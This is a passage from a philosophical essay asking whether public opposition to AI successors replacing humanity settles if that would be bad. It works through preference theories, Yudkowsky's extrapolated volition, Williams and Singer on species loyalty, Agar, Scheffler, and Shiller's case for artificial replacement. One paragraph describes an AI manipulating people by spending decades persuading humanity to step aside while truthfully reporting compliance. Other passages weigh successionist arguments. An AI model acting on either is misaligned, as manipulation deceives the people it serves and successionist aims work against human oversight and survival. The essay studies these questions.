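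All of these corrections replace what people say with what somebody else infers they would say. De Vita objects that this brings back the paternalism the theory was meant to avoid, because a policymaker can start from the result he favours and then attribute it to people's "true" preferences. Harsanyi conceded part of the point in a footnote. Nobody has direct access to the correct facts, so observers have to infer another person's informed preferences from the best information they have, and observers with different information will reach different results. If one observer is convinced that future machines will be conscious and happy and another that they will feel nothing, the two will attribute opposite informed preferences to the same voter, and asking her won't settle the disagreement because she doesn't know what the machines will feel either.

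### Wishes about a future one will not see

Fulfilling even a fully informed desire may not make a person better off. In the best-known example, from *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines meeting a stranger who seems to have a fatal disease and strongly wanting the stranger to be cured. They never meet again, and the stranger later recovers without Parfit ever hearing about it. If a person's life went better whenever one of their desires was fulfilled, the recovery would have improved Parfit's life. He found this implausible and turned to a theory that counts only desires about one's own life.

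A woman who wants there to be humans in the year 2500 will never find out whether there are. On the restricted theory their disappearance would not make her life worse, unless her wish was partly about her own life. It might be. If she has spent forty years compiling a dictionary for future speakers of her language, or has raised children in the hope of a long line of descendants, replacement could mean that the main project of her life had failed. Someone who simply dislikes the thought of machines inheriting the Earth has no such stake. (He could restate his wish as "I want to be a person whose species survives", but then Parfit could restate his as "I want to be a person whose stranger survives", and the restriction would exclude nothing.)

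Harsanyi went further. He thought a sensible person would give wishes about the distant future very little weight in her own utility, and that whatever weight she gave them, they should certainly not count toward social welfare. So one of the most thorough defenders of preference satisfaction would have ignored much of the opposition to a future without humans, though he would still have counted people's wishes not to be killed, impoverished or ruled by machines in their own lifetimes.

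Hausman's account leads to a similar result. He treats a preference as evidence of welfare only when it is well informed and self-interested, and little of the opposition to AI successors is both. The self-interested opposition is mostly about the next few decades, and respondents know little even about those. The opposition that concerns later centuries is mostly disinterested, so if it is evidence of any value, that value must come from something other than the preference.

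A preference theorist could instead hold that an outcome is good simply because people want it, whether or not it benefits them. Public opposition would then count again, but the theory would lose much of its appeal, because the obvious reason to care about satisfying people's preferences is that it does them good. The stranger's recovery is good for the stranger, but it's hard to see why it would be better because a man who will never hear of it once wanted it.

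### Whose preferences count

If wishes about the distant future do count, we still have to decide whose count. Suppose all 8 billion people alive now oppose a change that would create 100 billion successors, all of whom would endorse it. If every preference has the same weight, the successors' preferences outweigh those of everyone alive now.

| Which preferences count | In favour | Against | Result |
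|---|---|---|---|
| Those of people alive now | 0 | 8 billion | Against |
| Those of everyone who will exist if the change happens | 100 billion | 8 billion | In favour |
| The same, without preferences that the change creates | 0 | 8 billion | Against |
| The same, without wishes about what lies outside one's own life | 100 billion | 0 | In favour |

The last row assumes that the change comes after everyone now alive has died, so that their opposition is entirely about other people's lives.

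Counting only the preferences of people alive now seems too narrow, because it would allow us to bury waste that will poison people in three hundred years as long as nobody alive today objects. Counting the preferences of everyone who will exist avoids this, but then any group able to produce contented members quickly enough could outvote everybody else.

One could prevent that by excluding preferences that the change itself creates. De Vita makes a related argument about public policy, that people's attitudes to goods and rights depend partly on which ones the state already provides, so nobody can justify a distribution by citing preferences it led people to form. In the table, excluding such preferences gives the same result as counting only the living, but the two rules can differ. If the change came sooner, and 5 billion of the 8 billion lived through it and grew to like it, a new poll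 of the same 8 billion would show 5 billion to 3 billion in favour. With the new preferences excluded, the count would still be 8 billion to 0 against.

But the exclusion also means that if the 100 billion successors were going to hate their lives, their misery would not count. The philosopher Christoph Fehige suggested that a new preference adds nothing if it is satisfied but makes things worse if it is frustrated. Miserable successors would then count against the change, while contented ones would not count for it. However, contented future humans would not count in favour of continuing humanity either, and many opponents of replacement care a great deal about those humans.

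The table also leaves out the future that the change would displace. Suppose that without it another H billion humans would be born, all of whom would be glad that humanity had carried on. Score each satisfied preference as 1 and each frustrated one as −1:

total with the change = 100 − 8 = 92 billion

total without the change = 8 + H billion

The change has the higher total only if H is below 84 billion. Demographers estimate that roughly 117 billion humans have been born so far, so if as many again were born, the human future would have the higher total. Harsanyi's average is higher for the human future whatever H is, because everyone in it is satisfied and the average is 1. With the change, the 8 billion opponents lower the average to 92/108, or about 0.85.

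These results depend on giving every preference the same weight. If a successor's satisfaction counted double, the total with the change would be 192 billion and the average about 1.78. To justify any weight, we would have to compare the strength of a human's preferences with that of a digital mind's preferences. Harsanyi made such comparisons between people by imagining being the other person, and he attributed the desires people share to a common human nature. We may not share a nature with the successors that would help us imagine being them.

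We also cannot use preferences to choose the counting rule. People alive now might well favour a rule that counts only them, and the 100 billion would probably favour one that includes them, so we would already need a counting rule to settle the disagreement.

### Idealising a whole species

To avoid deciding in advance what humanity wants, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that a superintelligent AI should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. The AI would act only where those wishes agreed.

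Yudkowsky's simplest case is a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A, when the diamond is in box B. Nobody would think that handing him box A helped him. Most cases are harder, and Yudkowsky described three complications. "Spread" is unpredictability, where Fred's extrapolated wishes might come out differently depending on chance. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as when Fred would complain if he got a banana and also if he didn't. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to Fred as he is now. He would accept some wishes at once and others only after years of education, and he would find the most distant ones incomprehensible.

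A strong, clear wish held by 10% of humanity might cancel a weak, muddled one held by 60%, so agreement would not mean a simple majority. Yudkowsky also wanted the system to be cautious about approving changes and responsive to objections. For example, if our very distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we cannot follow, that might justify stopping anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes, but it would not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake now. Under such a rule, a prediction that wiser humans would welcome AI successors could justify replacing humanity only if confidence in the prediction was very high and the agreement very wide. Later in the same paper, however, he decided that rules of this kind might make the system too hard to revise and need not be part of its initial design.

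The proposal answers the counting question by stipulating that the extrapolation starts from the humans alive today, who decide whether to admit anyone else. Yudkowsky imagined a case in which most people have selfish extrapolated wishes and adopt a rule letting anyone with a computer do whatever they like with it, including creating innocent minds and torturing them. None of the voters would lose anything by the rule. He called an outcome of this general kind a real possibility, but thought that programmers who rigged the procedure to prevent it would be taking over the world.

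Yudkowsky was just as reluctant to treat present opinion as final. Much of America in 2000 would have horrified an American from 1800, and even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. He expected something about the far future to horrify us too, however well things went. He considered appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant person who would look at the predicted outcome and either approve it or switch the system off, but a judge who shared the public's current views might reject a good future.

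The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed the long reflection, which depends less on technology. Humanity would first make itself safe from extinction and other irreversible disasters, then spend as long as it needed, perhaps many centuries, debating what kind of future would be best before committing to one. Actual people would do the reflecting, so nobody would have to trust a computer's model of them. But the participants would change along the way. If digital minds appear, excluding them would prejudge one of the main questions, while including them could let whoever can create the most copies decide it.

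Both proposals assume that reflection would uncover a definite set of values. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has argued that there may be no such set. He considers the view that something is valuable for you if an idealised version of you would value it. If people had a fixed set of goals, idealising them would only require adding information. But people's desires, habits and intuitions conflict, and the idealising procedure has to resolve those conflicts. How it resolves them may depend on details such as the order in which a person reads the same books.

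Carlsmith considers three ways to choose the right procedure for idealising a person's preferences. The first is to find one that is best whatever anyone thinks of it, but even full information leaves open how to weigh conflicting values. The second is to use the procedure that the person now prefers, but she may be torn about that too, and she could be mistaken. The third is to use the one that her idealised self would prefer, which is circular, since almost any procedure, including brainwashing, produces someone who is glad to have gone through it.

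One of Carlsmith's examples comes close to the question of succession. He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who describes the best possible world as one of intricate machines that scatter patterns of light and compute something no human could understand. Carlsmith asks whether the machines are conscious, and his enlarged self replies that the closest short answer is no. The ordinary Carlsmith could choose a world of happy puppies instead, but his enlarged self tells him that would be a terrible mistake. It isn't clear that any fact would show which of them is right.

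Idealisation could still settle some questions, because many different procedures might agree on them. Carlsmith thinks that few of his possible idealised selves would want to spend their resources eating bricks. Similarly, nearly every idealised version of the public would probably reject a galaxy of paperclips. They could still disagree about a harder case, a civilisation of happy digital minds with no humans in it. Yudkowsky also recognised that different starting definitions might lead to different final answers, but this bothered him less, as long as the result was a good place to live. That reply is hard to accept if the procedure was supposed to tell us what a good place to live is.

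Carlsmith concludes that people must partly choose their values and cannot simply discover them by consulting a wiser self. He still hopes for more wisdom, and in The Trajectory's podcast interview *Joe Carlsmith*, his idea of a worthy successor is a wiser civilisation that uses AI as a set of tools, not an AI that replaces humanity.

### Going beyond preferences

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems act reliably in line with human values, have met the same difficulties in practice. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that the field relies too heavily on preferences. They point out that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that some values may not be measurable on a common scale. Someone who cares about both the survival of humanity and the happiness of a much larger number of digital minds may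 not have ranked the two before a pollster asks.

They also discuss how researchers infer preferences from behaviour. A common model assumes that people mostly choose what they prefer but sometimes slip:

P(choice) ∝ exp(β × expected utility of the choice)

When β is zero, people choose at random, and as it rises they choose the better option more reliably. Errors of this kind would tend to cancel out in a large poll, but people also make systematic errors. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), who show that behaviour alone is not enough to distinguish those errors from preferences. Even the hypothesis that people consistently act against their own preferences can fit the data. To correct a poll, we therefore have to assume something about which way people err, and we cannot test that assumption with the poll alone.

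Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems follow standards suited to their roles, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected negotiate and agree on these standards. This seems sensible for assistants, but applying it to the succession of humanity raises the counting problem again, because the beings most affected do not exist yet and cannot take part in the negotiation.

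*Constructive Alignment* (2026) raises a further concern about AI systems that influence what people want. If success means satisfying the preferences people express, a system that reshapes those preferences to win compliance can look as successful as one that respects them. An AI that spent twenty years persuading humanity to step aside could then truthfully report that it was doing what people wanted. The paper also raises the question of which preferences should have authority when short-term and long-term ones conflict. Waiting for public opinion to change would not answer that question, especially if AI systems were doing much of the persuading.

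### Today's opposition as a starting point

If idealised preferences determine what is good, the present majority against AI successors does not settle whether their civilisation would be bad. Nobody knows whether idealising people's preferences would weaken or strengthen their opposition. A person might drop her objection if she learned that future machines would have rich and happy lives, but she would probably object more strongly if she learned that they would feel nothing. Getting to know digital minds might make her fonder of them, while vividly imagining the last human generation might make the loss feel worse. Researchers can observe how people revise their answers after an afternoon of discussion, but those people are still far from fully informed.

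Later approval of a change does not by itself show that the change was good, because the change may have shaped the values of the people who approve. Later generations have often seen opposition to a change, such as interracial marriage, as prejudice, and our descendants may see opposition to AI successors in the same way. But we judge the America of 1800 by values that we hold because of what happened afterwards, and our descendants would judge us in the same way. I think our values on marriage are better, and not merely later, but a preference theorist has to explain what makes them better without assuming that the later view wins. A civilisation of digital minds would almost certainly approve of having replaced us, and it might approve even if it had done so by force.

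Uncertainty about the direction gives a preference theorist some reason to delay. If humanity declines to hand over its future, it can keep thinking and change its mind, which it couldn't do if it were extinct. But a permanent ban on artificial successors, if anyone could enforce one, would also prevent humanity from acting on a change of mind if it later came to favor them.

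## The view that attachment to humanity is a sound reason

Some philosophers think that human beings have a reason to care about humanity similar to a mother's reason to care about her son. She has a reason that strangers lack, because he is hers, and she can want him to survive a shipwreck without thinking that other people's sons are worth less. If humans do have such a reason, someone could have a good reason to oppose humanity's replacement even if the successors would have better lives than we do. This opposition would be weak evidence about the value of the successors' civilisation from a neutral standpoint, but it would not be a mistake that better-informed people should correct.

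### The human prejudice

The British philosopher Bernard Williams defended this kind of loyalty in *The Human Prejudice* (2006). He began by denying that there is a cosmic point of view. He thought Renaissance writers and Bertrand Russell had both assumed a scale of cosmic importance that does not exist. The Renaissance writers placed humans high on it, and Russell placed them low because space is so vast. Humans can still be important to one another, and someone who rescues a child before a dog need not believe that children have greater cosmic importance.

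Critics call this speciesism and compare it to racism. Google co-founder Larry Page is said to have accused Elon Musk of it for siding with humans against AI. Williams replied that few racists thought a person's race was a sufficient reason by itself. When they had to justify themselves, they made false claims about intelligence or character. But "It's a human being" needs no such support, because if we hear that people are trapped in a burning building, we send help without asking how intelligent or self-aware they are.

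Williams also thought that humans stand in a different relation to animals than to one another. Animals cannot ask for justifications or give them, so the only question about them is how we should treat them. But a white man who thinks that the only question about women or people of colour is how "we" should treat "them" is already prejudiced. This reply to the comparison with racism and sexism would not cover digital minds, which could presumably ask for justifications and give them, and Williams made the same point about intelligent aliens.

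Williams's first reply also has a weakness. A racist who stopped inventing reasons and simply preferred his own race would be no less objectionable. *A Sensible Speciesism?* defends Williams against the philosopher Julian Savulescu, who objected that Williams underestimated how similar speciesism is to racism and ignored how arbitrary species membership is. Perhaps the best defense of Williams is that any alternative also has to rest on some value it doesn't justify further. Peter Singer, the utilitarian philosopher and critic of speciesism, holds that killing humans is especially serious because of mental powers such as self-awareness and rationality. Williams asked why those powers should count when being human does not. We value them, but we also value human beings, and saying that a world with such powers is simply better would again assume a cosmic scale of value.

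Singer's deeper answer is that suffering matters no matter who suffers. Utilitarians sometimes explain this by imagining an ideal observer who is aware of all suffering and cares about it equally. Williams objected that anyone who really took on that much suffering, even for a few seconds, would want to annihilate the planet. The objection works against an observer who notices only suffering. An observer who was also aware of all the happiness might decide to spare the planet, and might also welcome a happier species.

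### The benevolent aliens

Williams imagined the arrival of aliens who are benevolent, reasonable and better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have found that too much loyalty to one's own species causes instability, so they intend to rid us, painlessly, of our prejudices and some of our culture. Some humans collaborate and others resist. Williams then supposed that the aliens, who know our history well, conclude that our prejudices are beyond reform and that this part of the universe will not improve until we are gone. Humans who wanted to free their ethics of all partiality to humanity might agree. If they hesitated, they could not rule out that their hesitation was another prejudice. Williams thought the only question left was "Which side are you on?"

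In Conversations with Tyler's *Peter Singer on Utilitarianism, Influence, and Controversial Ideas* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen described the case and said he knew no utilitarian who would fight alongside the aliens. "Okay, you've just met one," Singer said. He assumed that the aliens were wiser than us, gave full weight to human interests and had correctly calculated that a better world required us to go. Singer still sided with the aliens when Cowen changed the case so that they were no wiser than us, only happier and less stressed. When Cowen said that he was selling out his fellow humans, Singer answered that he owed his species no loyalty above the general good, and that this was not like supporting a football team.

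Singer's answer depends on being able to compare human and alien happiness, and he said he would not know what to do if there were no common measure. He also agreed that the language models of the time were not sentient, so his argument gave no support to handing the world over to them. Elsewhere in the conversation, he said that people who can't be sure of the right outcome should sometimes follow rules of thumb. Nobody will ever have the aliens' calculations, and the case for stepping aside would probably come from the companies that built the successors, or from the successors themselves, so a utilitarian would have good reason to distrust it.

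The disagreement remains even if the calculations are right. Singer proposes to add the aliens' happiness to ours, which doesn't require a cosmic point of view because theirs matters to them and ours matters to us. Williams can reply that nothing obliges us to add them. But if loyalty to one's own kind is a sound reason, it justifies the aliens in attacking as much as it justifies us in resisting. Williams quoted the egoist philosopher Max Stirner, who said that a tiger attacking him is in the right, and so is he when he strikes it down. Such loyalty can show that human opposition is not a mistake, but an impartial third party couldn't use it to decide who should win.

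### Values that belong to a species

Nicholas Agar, who accepts moderate enhancement, argued against radical enhancement in *Humanity's End* (2010). His view, which he called species-relativism, holds that experiences and ways of life that members of one species rightly value may have no value for members of another. Bronstein (2010), in *Book review*, illustrated the idea with chimpanzees. They are closely related to us, but few of us take much joy in picking lice out of each other's hair or eating ants off a stick. Radically enhanced beings might find as little value in our friendships and novels.

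Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Species-Relativist Argument* (2011) sets out the reasoning in steps:

1. Humans should pursue policies that promote or honour their values, and avoid policies that may fail to.
2. What members of one species rightly value may lack value for members of another.
3. Radical enhancement may create beings who are not human.
4. So it may create beings whose experiences and ways of life lack value for humans.
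5. So humans should not pursue radical enhancement.

The first step is very demanding, since almost any policy may fail to promote our values. Agar supports it with the precautionary principle, which says that even a small chance of a very bad outcome can justify avoiding a policy. But as Philosophical Disquisitions points out, anyone who uses the principle must specify how bad the outcome must be, how strong the evidence for it must be, and what the remedy is. A relativist also has trouble showing that the outcome is very bad. If posthumans lose interest in Jane Austen and love something we cannot understand, their lives may seem empty to us without being bad for them.

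Relativism also raises the question of why we should not become beings who can enjoy what posthumans enjoy. *Hughes, Bostrom Respond to Agar in Hastings Center Report*, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, argues that even if all value depends on human dispositions, things we could enjoy or even understand only after becoming posthuman may still be valuable for us. Agar objected that dogs have a far better sense of smell than we do, yet nobody thinks we are obliged to adopt their values. The reply grants that we have no general reason to value something just because some posthumans would. We therefore can't rule out that posthuman life has great value for us, but that is a much weaker claim than that we should pursue it.

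The dispute also affects idealised preferences, because an idealised self might be a radically enhanced one. In *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles*, Agar accepted that adults who expect to undergo radical cognitive enhancement should judge their present choices partly by what their future selves will know. Everyone else may reject the authority of an enhanced judge who thinks their love for a spouse is worthless unless it contributes to posthuman ends. This seems right about love, which doesn't need a cleverer person's approval. It is less convincing about beliefs, since a cleverer judge might know that digital minds feel pain.

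*Enhancement and the Conservative Bias* separates the question of whether a person would survive radical enhancement from the question of whether what makes her survival worth having would survive it. Agar is mainly concerned with the second question, which resembles the philosopher G. A. Cohen's concern for keeping valuable things that already exist. An enhanced woman could remain the same person and remember her marriage perfectly, yet have no interest in it.

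Agar has since partly retracted his position. In *How going to space changes the debate about radical human enhancement* (2025), he still allows that radical enhancement may be imprudent and immoral for people who stay on Earth, but thinks it may be essential for people who settle in space. If a new project such as settling space can change which enhancements make sense, species-relativism gives no permanent reason to reject radical ones.

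### Whether artificial heirs could take our place

The American philosopher Samuel Scheffler, in *The Afterlife* (2012), argued that much of what we value depends on humanity continuing after we die. He asks how you would react if you knew that you would live a normal lifespan but that an asteroid would destroy the Earth thirty days after your death. Scheffler thinks you would be dismayed and lose interest in many of your activities. Cancer researchers would have little reason to continue, because a cure may be decades away and would help patients only briefly. Knowing that we ourselves will die does not have this effect, since people cheerfully work on cures they do not expect to live to see.

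Some of the dismay would be about loved ones dying early. Scheffler removes this concern with a second case, taken from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humans have become infertile and the last generation is growing old. Nobody has to die early, but he still expects widespread apathy and despair. If he is right, we care more in some respects about the existence of future strangers than about our own survival.

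This would give opponents of replacement a larger personal stake than Parfit's example of the stranger suggests. Ordinary work and traditions would get part of their point from the people who come later, just like the dictionary the woman spent forty years on for future speakers.

Scheffler admits that he is guessing at how people would react. Susan Wolf and Harry Frankfurt, who commented on the lectures, doubted that activities such as painting would lose their appeal. Even if people did lose confidence in what they were doing, they might be mistaken. Scheffler finds it hard to believe that they would be mistaken about cancer research but is less certain about intellectual work.

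A peaceful handover to AI, like Tegmark's "Descendants" scenario, would resemble the infertility case except that humanity would have heirs. Whether those heirs could restore the point of an activity depends on the activity. Digital minds could read our novels, finish our proofs and continue research in Bulgarian military history, Scheffler's example of research that might come to seem pointless. But they would have no use for a cure for cancer, and our languages and religions would survive only if the digital minds adopted them. They might also offer nothing to a couple who had hoped for grandchildren.

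In a footnote, Scheffler discusses a similar possibility, in which a new species of nonhuman persons appears just as humans disappear. He thinks it might provide some consolation, depending on what the species was like and how its history related to ours, but he doubts it would seem as good as the survival of humans. People want a personal relation to the future. They want the world after their death to be like a party they had to leave early, and he suspects that a world of nonhumans would feel more like a gathering of strangers.

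The philosopher John Danaher, writing for IEET, puts the boundary elsewhere. He reads Scheffler as allowing later generations to be non-human as long as they are human-like, with similar goals and a similar kind of personhood. In *The Importance of the Collective Afterlife for Human Values*, Blumenthal-Barby asks how different from humans they could be and still console us, and notes that Scheffler did not think caregiver robots would suffice. But those robots only look after the last humans in old age, so Scheffler's remark is little evidence about whether non-human successors could console us.

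In *Reasons of Meaning to Abhor the End of the Human Race*, Metz (2016) thinks we have reason to care about humanity's future more because we are attached to humanity than because we can contribute to its future. Artificial heirs could receive whatever we contribute, but they would find it harder to satisfy our attachment, just as meeting an equally charming woman does not console a widower for the loss of his wife.

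Artificial heirs might satisfy our attachment to humanity better than Scheffler's footnote suggests. His nonhuman persons appear suddenly, but digital minds that had learned from human writing and grown up among humans might feel much less like strangers. After ten thousand years, they might preserve more of today's culture than our biological descendants would. Scheffler would reply that the survival of human beings matters to us even though we know their values will change in ways we would not welcome.

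Scheffler's argument is also weaker against a distant replacement than a near one. He takes for granted that human life will end some day, and few people give up their work because of this. If humanity's end in the remote future doesn't undermine what we do now, its replacement then shouldn't either.

### Repugnance and designed children

People who object to cloning or artificial minds often cannot say why. In *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (1998), the American bioethicist Leon Kass argued that this need not count against their objections. Writing after the birth of Dolly, the cloned sheep, he granted that revulsion is not an argument and that people now calmly accept some things that once revolted them. But in crucial cases he considered revulsion "the emotional expression of deep wisdom". He gave the example of incest between father and daughter, arguing that the genetic risks of inbreeding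 do not fully explain our horror at it. He put the burden of argument on those who dismiss widespread repugnance as timidity or superstition.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum made the opposite case in *Hiding from Humanity* (2004). She argued that disgust is typically about contamination and can arise when no one has done harm. Dominant groups have directed it at Jews, women, gay men and people of low caste, and have used it to justify oppressing them. Nussbaum trusted indignation more because it concerns a wrong that people can explain to others. By this standard, the fear that AI successors would kill people counts as a reason to oppose them, but merely finding them creepy does not.

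Disgust is good evidence that something is bad only if its likelihood ratio is high, meaning that people feel it much more often towards bad things than towards harmless or good ones. Kass's other examples, which include cannibalism and the mutilation of corpses, show that people feel disgust at bad things, but Nussbaum's examples suggest that it is not much rarer towards harmless or good ones. Reproductive technology gives similar grounds for doubt. In an essay excerpted on Contemporary Thinkers, Kass warned of a "post-human future" and listed in vitro fertilisation, the Pill and Prozac among the transforming powers already here, but few people now feel disgust at any of these.

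Kass also called cloning a form of despotism over the child, and he thought a clone would lack the independence that comes from knowing one was a surprise. Two philosophers later made related objections to designing children. In *The Future of Human Nature* (2003), Jürgen Habermas worried that a person whose parents chose her genes might not see herself as the sole author of her life or as their equal, because she could rebel against her upbringing but not her genome. Michael Sandel, in *The Case against Perfection* (2007), worried more about the parents, who might lose the ability to accept a child as a gift.

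These objections oppose the act of designing someone, so they do not show that a world of enhanced people would be worse to live in. They could apply even more strongly to digital minds, whose makers might choose their entire character. But Habermas's objection would then be on behalf of the digital minds, and would have little to do with attachment to humanity.

### Gradual enhancement and alien minds

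In *Humanity's End*, Agar criticised four advocates of radical enhancement, including the sociologist James Hughes, who disagreed with him for the next fifteen years. In *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans*, Hughes (2026) still thinks Agar's argument fails against enhanced humans, but now thinks it succeeds against artificial superintelligence.

Agar's argument depends on a sharp break between humans and their successors, but Hughes sees no such break in human enhancement. Glasses, vaccines and cochlear implants changed what human bodies can do without creating a separate species. A woman who gets a neural prosthesis for dementia, and later a gene therapy that slows her ageing, is still someone's daughter, and she still votes, pays taxes and grieves. People become enhanced one at a time, through medical systems that democracies can regulate.

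Hughes expects superintelligent machines to arrive all at once. Even their builders would not understand them, and they would come from a much wider range of possible minds than evolution has produced in mammals. Even if the machines were benevolent, humans would live under a power they could not understand. Hughes proposes something like a strict immigration policy for machines rather than a permanent ban. They would gain legal status as they earned trust. To join the moral community, they would have to be willing to live with humans in rough equality, under moral codes that each side can understand.

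The contrast depends on speed and equality as much as on biology. A thousand small changes, each leaving a daughter recognisable to her mother, could eventually produce descendants as strange to us as we are to chimpanzees. Agar also feared that large differences in ability would end moral reciprocity. Bronstein reports that Agar suggested people with many centuries to live would have good reasons to experiment medically on those with only decades. Hughes wants democracies to distribute enhancements fairly, but he also describes billionaires as hostile posthumans who already escape democratic control, which makes fair distribution hard to count on. Machines might also arrive more gradually than Hughes expects.

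The contrast between replacement and enhancement still seems sound for the enhancements that pollsters usually ask about. Replacement would end humanity, while a brain chip that speeds up thinking would leave its owner with the same family and most of the same loyalties. *In Defense of the ‘Human Prejudice’* (Patrone 2013) brought Williams's essay into the debate over genetic enhancement, but loyalty to human beings gives little reason to oppose making some of them healthier or cleverer. It gives much reason to oppose only radical enhancement, which might produce beings with whom we share almost nothing.

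Respondents to the AIMS survey were at least as willing to ban AI-enhanced humans as sentient AI. If attachment to humanity justifies their opposition to sentient AI, it justifies much less of their opposition to enhancement. Some of the remaining opposition to enhancement may have other good grounds, such as the fear that everyone would feel pressure to get an implant.

### How much partiality allows

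A father may spend his savings on his own daughter's education when a stranger's daughter needs the money more, but he may not steal the stranger's savings to pay for it. Declining to create digital minds is more like favoring his daughter than like stealing. Agar relied on this difference to answer the charge of speciesism. Bronstein explains that Agar contrasted racism and sexism, which harm people who exist, with "mere existential prejudice", which concerns beings who may never exist. Once digital minds existed, deleting them or making them suffer for our convenience would be more like the theft. Williams also accepted that appeals to group loyalty often come with violence and lies about outsiders, and he thought critics of speciesism were often right about how people treat animals.

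A ban on enhancement, by contrast, has drawbacks for people who are already alive and want to be enhanced. They are human, so loyalty to humanity is a reason to help them as well as a possible reason to stop them.

Defenders of partiality toward humanity do better to claim that we may decline to create successors, however many there might be, and to accept that digital minds who already exist have strong claims on us. An alternative is to count each human's interests w times as much as a digital mind's. Eight billion humans would then outweigh 100 billion equally happy digital minds if w were above 12.5. If there could be 10²⁰ digital minds, w would have to exceed 12.5 billion. Anyone who accepted that figure would have to prefer the torture of 12 billion digital minds to the same torture of one human, which is monstrous.

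Some opponents of AI successors do not rely on partiality. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) argues that human-like rights require consciousness, and that current neural networks are unlikely to have it. It adds that even if these systems were conscious, their consciousness would be the wrong kind for personhood, partly because they increasingly work in swarms. The charge of speciesism does not apply to this argument, but unlike Williams's argument, it would lose its force if someone built a machine with the right kind of mind.

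Savulescu complained that Williams's argument depends on internalism, the disputed theory that people have a reason to do something only if it connects with what they already care about. If internalism is true, loyalty to humanity is a reason only for people who feel it. Singer says he feels none, and a generation that grew up closer to digital minds than to other humans might feel little.

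## The view that a better successor outweighs what people prefer

Someone who feels no special loyalty to humanity can judge replacement by the lives that would follow it. If those lives would be better than ours, or just as good and far more numerous, replacement might improve the future even though most people alive now do not want it. The argument runs as follows:

1. How good a future is depends on the lives in it.
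2. A life does not count for less because it is artificial.
3. Artificial minds could have lives at least as good as human lives, and there could be far more of them.
4. So a future in which artificial minds replaced humanity could be better than one in which humans carried on.
5. So people's reluctance to be replaced is a cost to weigh against the gain, and does not settle whether such a future would be good.

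AI successionism is the view that AI should, or may rightly, succeed humanity even if humans die out. It often rests on an argument like this. But someone could accept every step of the argument and still oppose any replacement that is likely to happen, because the argument is only about what artificial lives could be like.

### Shiller's case for stepping aside

The philosopher Derek Shiller gives the fullest academic statement of this view in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). He assumes that we will be able to build artificial minds that match natural ones in every way that matters morally, so that they could fall in love, write novels and be happy or unhappy. He also assumes that we could fairly easily leave out the traits that make human lives go badly, such as frailty, cruelty and wanting things we cannot have. We have these traits because evolution favoured whatever helped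 our ancestors survive, whether or not it made them happy.

Shiller's main moral premise is that we should make later generations much better off whenever this requires comparatively little sacrifice from us, even if our choice changes who will exist. He supports it with a comparison to climate change. Suppose a government burns cheap coal for decades. Its policy affects who meets whom and when they have children, so after two centuries everyone in the hotter world may owe their existence to it. If their lives are worth living, the policy has not made any of them worse off. Most people still think the policy is wrong, apparently because it replaced better lives with worse ones. Shiller argues that the same reason should lead us to bring about better lives when we can do so with little sacrifice.

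Shiller questions the possible objection that harming the future is worse than failing to improve it. He doubts that this distinction holds up when our choices determine who will exist, because there is then no fixed group of people whose well-being we could lower. He adds that nearly every policy with long-run effects makes the future better in some ways and worse in others, so if only the harms counted, we could hardly do anything.

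The comparison works well against the view that only identifiable victims matter, but less well against the view that we owe future generations a decent world but not the best one available. Shiller's principle resembles Savulescu's view that parents should choose, from the children they could have, the one likely to have the best life. But a couple expecting a happy child might reasonably feel no duty to have a different, happier one instead.

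Shiller concludes that once we can design creatures that live significantly better lives than ours and use resources more efficiently, we should bring about our extinction to make room for them. He rules out force and mass suicide. Each generation could instead be smaller than the one before, and the last humans would have their artificial progeny for company. He does not say anyone should be barred from having children, and he leaves open whether replacement is a duty or merely "the good and decent thing for us to do".

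He answers three objections. The first is that some imperfection makes lives better. He replies that we could give artificial minds the right amount of it, and that it would be a remarkable coincidence if humans already had that amount. The second is that we could perfect human beings instead. He replies that this would probably be harder than starting afresh, and that human bodies would still need a lot of food and space. The third is that humans add to the diversity of the world. He replies that artificial minds could vary much more than humans do, and that we could keep a token number of humans in small communities.

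That last concession matters more than Shiller suggests. If a small human population would use almost no resources, efficiency gives little reason for human extinction, and the dispute is mostly about who gets the rest. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, compare three ways to divide resources: all to humans, all to digital minds, or 99.99% to digital minds and 0.01% to humans. Someone who wants the greatest total well-being should find the split about 99.99% as good as giving digital minds everything. Ordinary humans might find it more than 90% as good as having everything, because advanced technology would make even 0.01% far more than all the wealth that exists today. The difficulty is making sure that the digital minds keep to the agreement once they vastly outnumber us.

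Philosophers seem to have written few direct replies to Shiller. Truthdig's *A Tale of Two Extinctions* cites him among thinkers it describes as no less set on eliminating our species than those who want to end life because it contains suffering. He does want our species to end, but without anyone being killed, and he would withdraw the proposal if the successors' lives would be no better than ours.

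### Whether artificial lives would be as good

Few critics say that biology matters in itself. Shulman and Bostrom propose that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. Even *Why I am not a successionist*, which opposes replacement out of a preference for the author's own kind, concedes that a definition of value that required biological humans would be hard to justify.

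However, the principle doesn't settle whether a computer could have the same experience as a human. *New Paper in Draft* (2026), a blog post on theories of consciousness, describes the two main camps. Functionalists hold that anything organised in the right way would be conscious, whatever it is made of, while biologicists hold that the biological details are crucial. If the biologicists are right, artificial lives might count equally in principle, but no computer would ever have one.

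If digital minds can be conscious, there are good reasons to think they could live well on little energy. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy that keeps one human alive for a month might run ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life. Digital minds could also think thousands of times faster than we do, and so fit thousands of years of experience into one. Their pleasures might be more intense too, because designers could correct an imbalance left by evolution. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, whereas no single meal improves them much, so selection favored intense pain more strongly than intense pleasure.

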